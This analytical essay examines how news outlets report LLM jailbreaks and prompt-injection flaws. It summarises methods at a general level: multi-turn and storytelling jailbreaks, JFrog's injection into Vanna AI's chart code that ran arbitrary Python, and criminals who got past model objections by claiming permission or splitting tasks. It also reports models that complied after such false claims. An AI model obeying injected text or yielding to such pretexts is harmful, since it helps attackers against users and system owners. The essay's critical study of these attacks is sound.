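Success rates may also depend on whether content filters were on. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, criticized earlier evaluations for testing models without the filters that real products usually have. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* came closer to normal use by testing 17 public services with whatever protections each had in November 2024. Bad Likert Judge succeeded 45.9% of the time on requests for harmful content, well below the roughly 75%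 in the original test. The services, requests and scoring were different, so filters may not account for the whole gap. The same study found that simply placing the request in a story worked better, with success rates of 52.1% to 73.9% in a single message, so a newly named jailbreak that makes the news isn't necessarily the most effective one available.

Success rates also depend on who judged the responses and what counted as success. Techopedia tried Bad Likert Judge on three chatbots in January 2025 and called it "100% effective". By its own account, the answers were mostly general descriptions that anyone could find online, and Gemini refused to write malicious code. On Unit 42's scale, a relevant answer without enough detail to be harmful scores 2 out of 3. NeuralTrust's June test did not count a response with a safety warning as a success. By that rule, Skeleton Key would have failed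 on all seven models that Microsoft listed as fully compliant, because their answers came with warnings.

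## Judging severity and finding the AI companies' response

Of the eight articles, the one on Vanna AI makes severity easiest to judge. Vanna is a Python library that lets people question a database in ordinary language. The Hacker News called the flaw "high-severity" and gave its number in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-5565. It also reported that the flaw scored 8.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and that an attacker could use it to run commands on the computer that hosts Vanna.

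Vanna uses a language model to turn the user's question into a database query and then to write Python code that charts the results. Vanna runs that code automatically. JFrog, which reported the flaw, found that text from the question could reach the charting step and change the code. A crude attempt to override Vanna's instructions failed because the model's reply was not a valid query. JFrog then put its instruction inside a valid query, and the resulting code listed the files on the test computer. An attacker could run any other Python code the same way.

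Readers can also tell from the article whether the flaw affects them. It does if outsiders can send text to Vanna's "ask" function with charts switched on, as they are by default. A company running Vanna on a public website would need to act quickly, while an analyst using it alone would have much less to fear. The article credits another researcher, Tong Liu, with finding the flaw independently, but omits a second catalog number, CVE-2024-5826, which came from Liu's report, so readers who look the flaw up could mistake it for two separate flaws.

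### Jailbreaks have no standard score

None of the jailbreaks in these articles has a CVSS severity score, so the headlines rely on success rates and company names. The Hacker News's headline for Bad Likert Judge includes "Over 60%", and its headline for Echo Chamber refers to "LLMs Like OpenAI and Google", which are companies rather than models. The GPT-5 headline combines a jailbreak with attacks "Exposing Cloud and IoT Systems" (IoT means internet-connected devices). The jailbreak got GPT-5 to write illicit instructions but didn't expose either kind of system. Other researchers attacked cloud storage and a smart home through indirect prompt injection.

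The articles are worded more cautiously than their headlines. Bad Likert Judge "could be used" to get past guardrails and produce "potentially harmful" responses, and Echo Chamber "could be leveraged" to trick popular models. But the Vanna flaw also "could be exploited", although JFrog had already run code with it. "Could" is the site's usual word for an attack that researchers have demonstrated, and it doesn't indicate how likely the attack is to hurt anyone. Lakshmanan also wrote in The Hacker News that Echo Chamber works "irrespective of the safeguards put in place", a much stronger claim than NeuralTrust's tests on five models can support.

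There is still no agreed scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged this in mid-2026 when it published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The draft combines scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
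- How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the scoring stops at 0. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in logging software. That would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output would rate 0.

The four questions don't cover the success rate, the number that appears most often in these headlines. The articles rarely contain enough information to answer the first question, because the underlying tests measured whether a model produced forbidden content, not whether that content would help anyone who had a search engine. Anthropic's draft isn't neutral, though. Shortly before publishing it, the company had argued that a reported jailbreak of its own model was minor because other models could do the same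 things, and the draft gives that argument decisive weight. The draft also doesn't cover hate speech, self-harm or most of the other categories in the Unit 42 and NeuralTrust tests.

### What happens to the researchers' caveats

Lakshmanan's Deceptive Delight article includes Unit 42's warning against concluding that AI is inherently unsafe. His Bad Likert Judge article leaves out a similar warning from Unit 42, that the technique targets edge cases and doesn't necessarily reflect typical use of these models. Without it, a reader could mistake a deliberate attack for something that might happen in an ordinary conversation.

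The Deceptive Delight article also makes it unclear whose opinion the reader is getting. The line that models are unlikely ever to be "completely immune" reads as Lakshmanan's own judgment, but Unit 42 had already reached that conclusion about jailbreaks in its report. Lakshmanan extended it to hallucinations, but his article is not a second, independent opinion on jailbreaks.

The Hacker News was right to tone down HiddenLayer's claim in its March 2024 article on Gemini. HiddenLayer's *New Google Gemini Vulnerability Enabling Profound Misuse* (2024) described an attacker's ability to manipulate another user's queries and output as "an entirely new threat". The Hacker News told its readers that the vulnerabilities "are not novel" and exist in other models, according to the copy of the article on Vulners, a vulnerability database. HiddenLayer researcher Kenneth Yeung also told Dark Reading,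 for *Google's Gemini AI Vulnerable to Content Manipulation*, that the problems were not unique to Gemini.

### Whose response each article includes

The table covers six of the eight articles and two later ones on flaws in OpenAI's products.

| Article | Company or product affected | Response in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, March 2024 | Google | Spokesperson's statement and limits on election questions |
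| Vanna AI, June 2024 | Vanna | Hardening guide for users |
| Deceptive Delight, October 2024 | Eight unnamed models | None |
| Bad Likert Judge, January 2025 | Six named companies | None |
| Echo Chamber, June 2025 | OpenAI and Google | None |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI and others | None |
| Hidden reasoning, October 2026 | OpenAI | Confirmation, fix and reward, all according to the researchers |
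| Lockdown Mode, November 2026 | OpenAI | Date of the fix |

Vanna's maintainer responded by adding a guide rather than fixing the flaw. JFrog mentioned only that the guide had been added. The Hacker News was more useful because it explained the guide's contents: the charting feature can generate arbitrary code, so anyone who exposes it to outsiders should run it in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the system.

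The Deceptive Delight article has a good reason for not including a company response. SecurityWeek's *‘Deceptive Delight’ Jailbreak Tricks Gen-AI by Embedding Unsafe Topics in Benign Narratives* pointed out that Unit 42 had not named the eight models, so there was no obvious company to ask. The next three articles all name companies, but none mentions a request for comment, so readers can't tell whether the companies declined to answer or nobody asked.

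The Gemini article is the only one of the six that includes a statement from the model's maker. Google told The Hacker News that it regularly tests its models with simulated attacks, trains them to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection, and keeps improving its safeguards. This was a stock reply that doesn't address HiddenLayer's findings, and SC Media's *Google Gemini bugs enable prompt leaks, injection via Workspace plugin* printed it almost word for word.

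SC Media got a more detailed response from Google, however, which said that there was no evidence of attackers using the vulnerabilities to harm Gemini users, and that spam filters in Gmail and Google Drive help keep malicious instructions away from the model. SC Media also described the tests more fully. To show that Gemini could leak its hidden instructions, the researchers planted a secret passphrase in instructions they had written themselves and got the model to reveal it. A reader of The Hacker News might not realize that they had not extracted a real company's secrets.

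### The two OpenAI articles of late 2026

Swati Khandelwal, not Lakshmanan, wrote The Hacker News' *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Let Researchers Bypass Hidden Reasoning Protections* (2026). The article, published on October 27, describes a way to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. The security firm Xint found the flaw in a feature that compresses long conversations. According to Xint, OpenAI confirmed the problem, fixed it on October 23 and paid a $6,000 reward.

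Khandelwal was unusually careful about the limits of the finding. Xint had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, using its own puzzles, and had not checked the newer GPT-6 Astra. It did not claim to reach other users' data, and it could not prove that the copied text matched the model's real reasoning. Khandelwal also told readers that the method was a demonstration and that no one had seen it used in an attack. Any of the jailbreak articles would have been better with a similar paragraph on limits.

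Lakshmanan's November 5 article is about a way around Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits how data can leave a conversation. The Hacker News described the flaw as "now-patched" in the first sentence, so readers learn immediately that they have nothing to install. Later in the article, it gave September 18 as the date of OpenAI's fix.

This improvement is probably due more to the subject than to the reporter. Both articles are about faults in the software around a model, which a company can fix on a specific date. A jailbreak exploits what the model learned in training, and the company may only be able to make the jailbreak work less often. A reporter can still say whether the company knew about the jailbreak, could reproduce it and had done anything to address it.

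### Sources that sell defenses

The Hacker News's August 2025 GPT-5 article depends heavily on seven security companies with something to sell: NeuralTrust, SPLX, Zenity Labs, Aim Labs, Trend Micro, Straiker and SafeBreach. The only other researchers in it came from Tel Aviv University and the Technion, and they had worked with SafeBreach. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, sent the site a statement that ends by saying the company "already has deployed protections available" against such attacks. An editor could have cut that advertisement without losing any news. When the site covered JFrog's report on Vanna, it left out the closing section, which promotes JFrog's own code scanner.

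These companies' interests matter most when they choose which result to emphasize. The article quotes SPLX's verdict that the raw, unguarded GPT-5 is "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box", but gives no numbers. According to a summary from United Nations University, GPT-5 failed 89% of SPLX's tests with no added instructions, 43% with a basic set and 45% with SPLX's own hardened set. Businesses would normally add some instructions, so few would deploy the version that failed 89% of the tests. A 43% failure rate is still poor, and SPLX's hardening did not improve on it.

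The article gives no success rate for the GPT-5 jailbreak. Its sample prompt shows how innocent the opening of such a conversation can look, but not how harmful the answers were. In NeuralTrust's later tests, Echo Chamber succeeded less than a fifth of the time on two smaller GPT-5 models, although those tests did not use the same storytelling technique.

There is a reasonable case for writing articles this way, partly because it is fast. The Vanna article appeared on the same day as JFrog's report, and the Gemini article appeared one day after HiddenLayer's. An administrator running Vanna could have learned about the flaw and the recommended protection within hours. The articles also name their sources and direct readers to the full reports, so readers can usually fill in the omissions easily. Speed is valuable for a software flaw with a known remedy, but less so for a jailbreak, because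 most readers can do nothing about one that day. Publishing quickly also doesn't rule out asking for comment, since the Gemini article was among the fastest and included Google's reply.

### What attackers did in 2026

The jailbreak articles cover what researchers managed to do, but in August 2026 Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published evidence of what criminals do. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave records of users' prompts on the computers where they run, and Talos had collected many of these records from attackers who left them exposed.

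Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the models usually complied. Others presented the work as a security exercise or divided it into harmless-looking parts. When a bulk-mail operator asked whether a campaign was legal, the model objected that the recipients had never signed up. The operator claimed, without evidence, that they were former users, and the model dropped its objection. Another model began refusing someone who was building tools to flood websites with traffic, but only after supplying the basic version. That person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

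The results depended heavily on the attackers' own ability. Novices produced working tools with few functions and struggled to improve them, while skilled attackers built highly effective systems. These findings suggest that a jailbreak's name and success rate matter less to real-world harm than the articles imply, since criminals were getting help without one, and that weak guardrails matter more. The evidence is limited because attackers careless enough to expose their records may not be typical, and Cisco, too, sells AI security products. Talos also gave its report early to one outlet, Axios, for *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so The Hacker News is not the only outlet whose reporters get favored access to research.

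In *Proprietary Problems*, another Cisco team, Conley and Chang (2026), had tested how well 15 newer models from five companies resist persistent attackers, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success rates for the multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. The rate rose from 2.19% on single prompts to 11.16% over several turns for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, while Amazon's Nova Lite resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by almost 45 percentage points. The multi-turn attacks that Lakshmanan covered in 2024 and 2025 were clearly not obsolete, but the danger varied widely between models and even between settings. Like Unit 42, the researchers tested models without the content filters and developers' instructions that a finished product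 may have.

Those May 27 results also show that other outlets can exaggerate severity. On July 27, Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put an 88% success rate in a headline about biological weapons. The number matches the highest overall rate in Cisco's May report, which covered many kinds of harmful content, so it is probably not the success rate for bioweapon requests.

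### What a company's reply can add

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots. A short article based only on that post would have reported a jailbreak of one of the most capable public models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* included the company's response, which was much more specific than Google's in 2024. Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that separate classifiers guard against the most dangerous uses and stay on even if someone gets past the model's own refusals.

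Screenshots alone could not have settled which model wrote the text. Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which might explain the outputs that Anthropic disowned. But Anthropic's statement that this was not a jailbreak depends on a narrow definition, which requires defeating the core safeguards and getting real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Under the ordinary definition, getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse is enough. Anthropic's later draft scale for rating jailbreaks even includes a level for those that give an attacker nothing new.

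Anthropic believed that another reported jailbreak had prompted the government order that made it disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. This information bears directly on severity, and a success rate could not have provided it. However, Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government's letter had given no details to compare with the company's account.

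Fable 5 had returned by July 1 with a new classifier. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure applies only to that technique and does not show whether the jailbreak had been dangerous.
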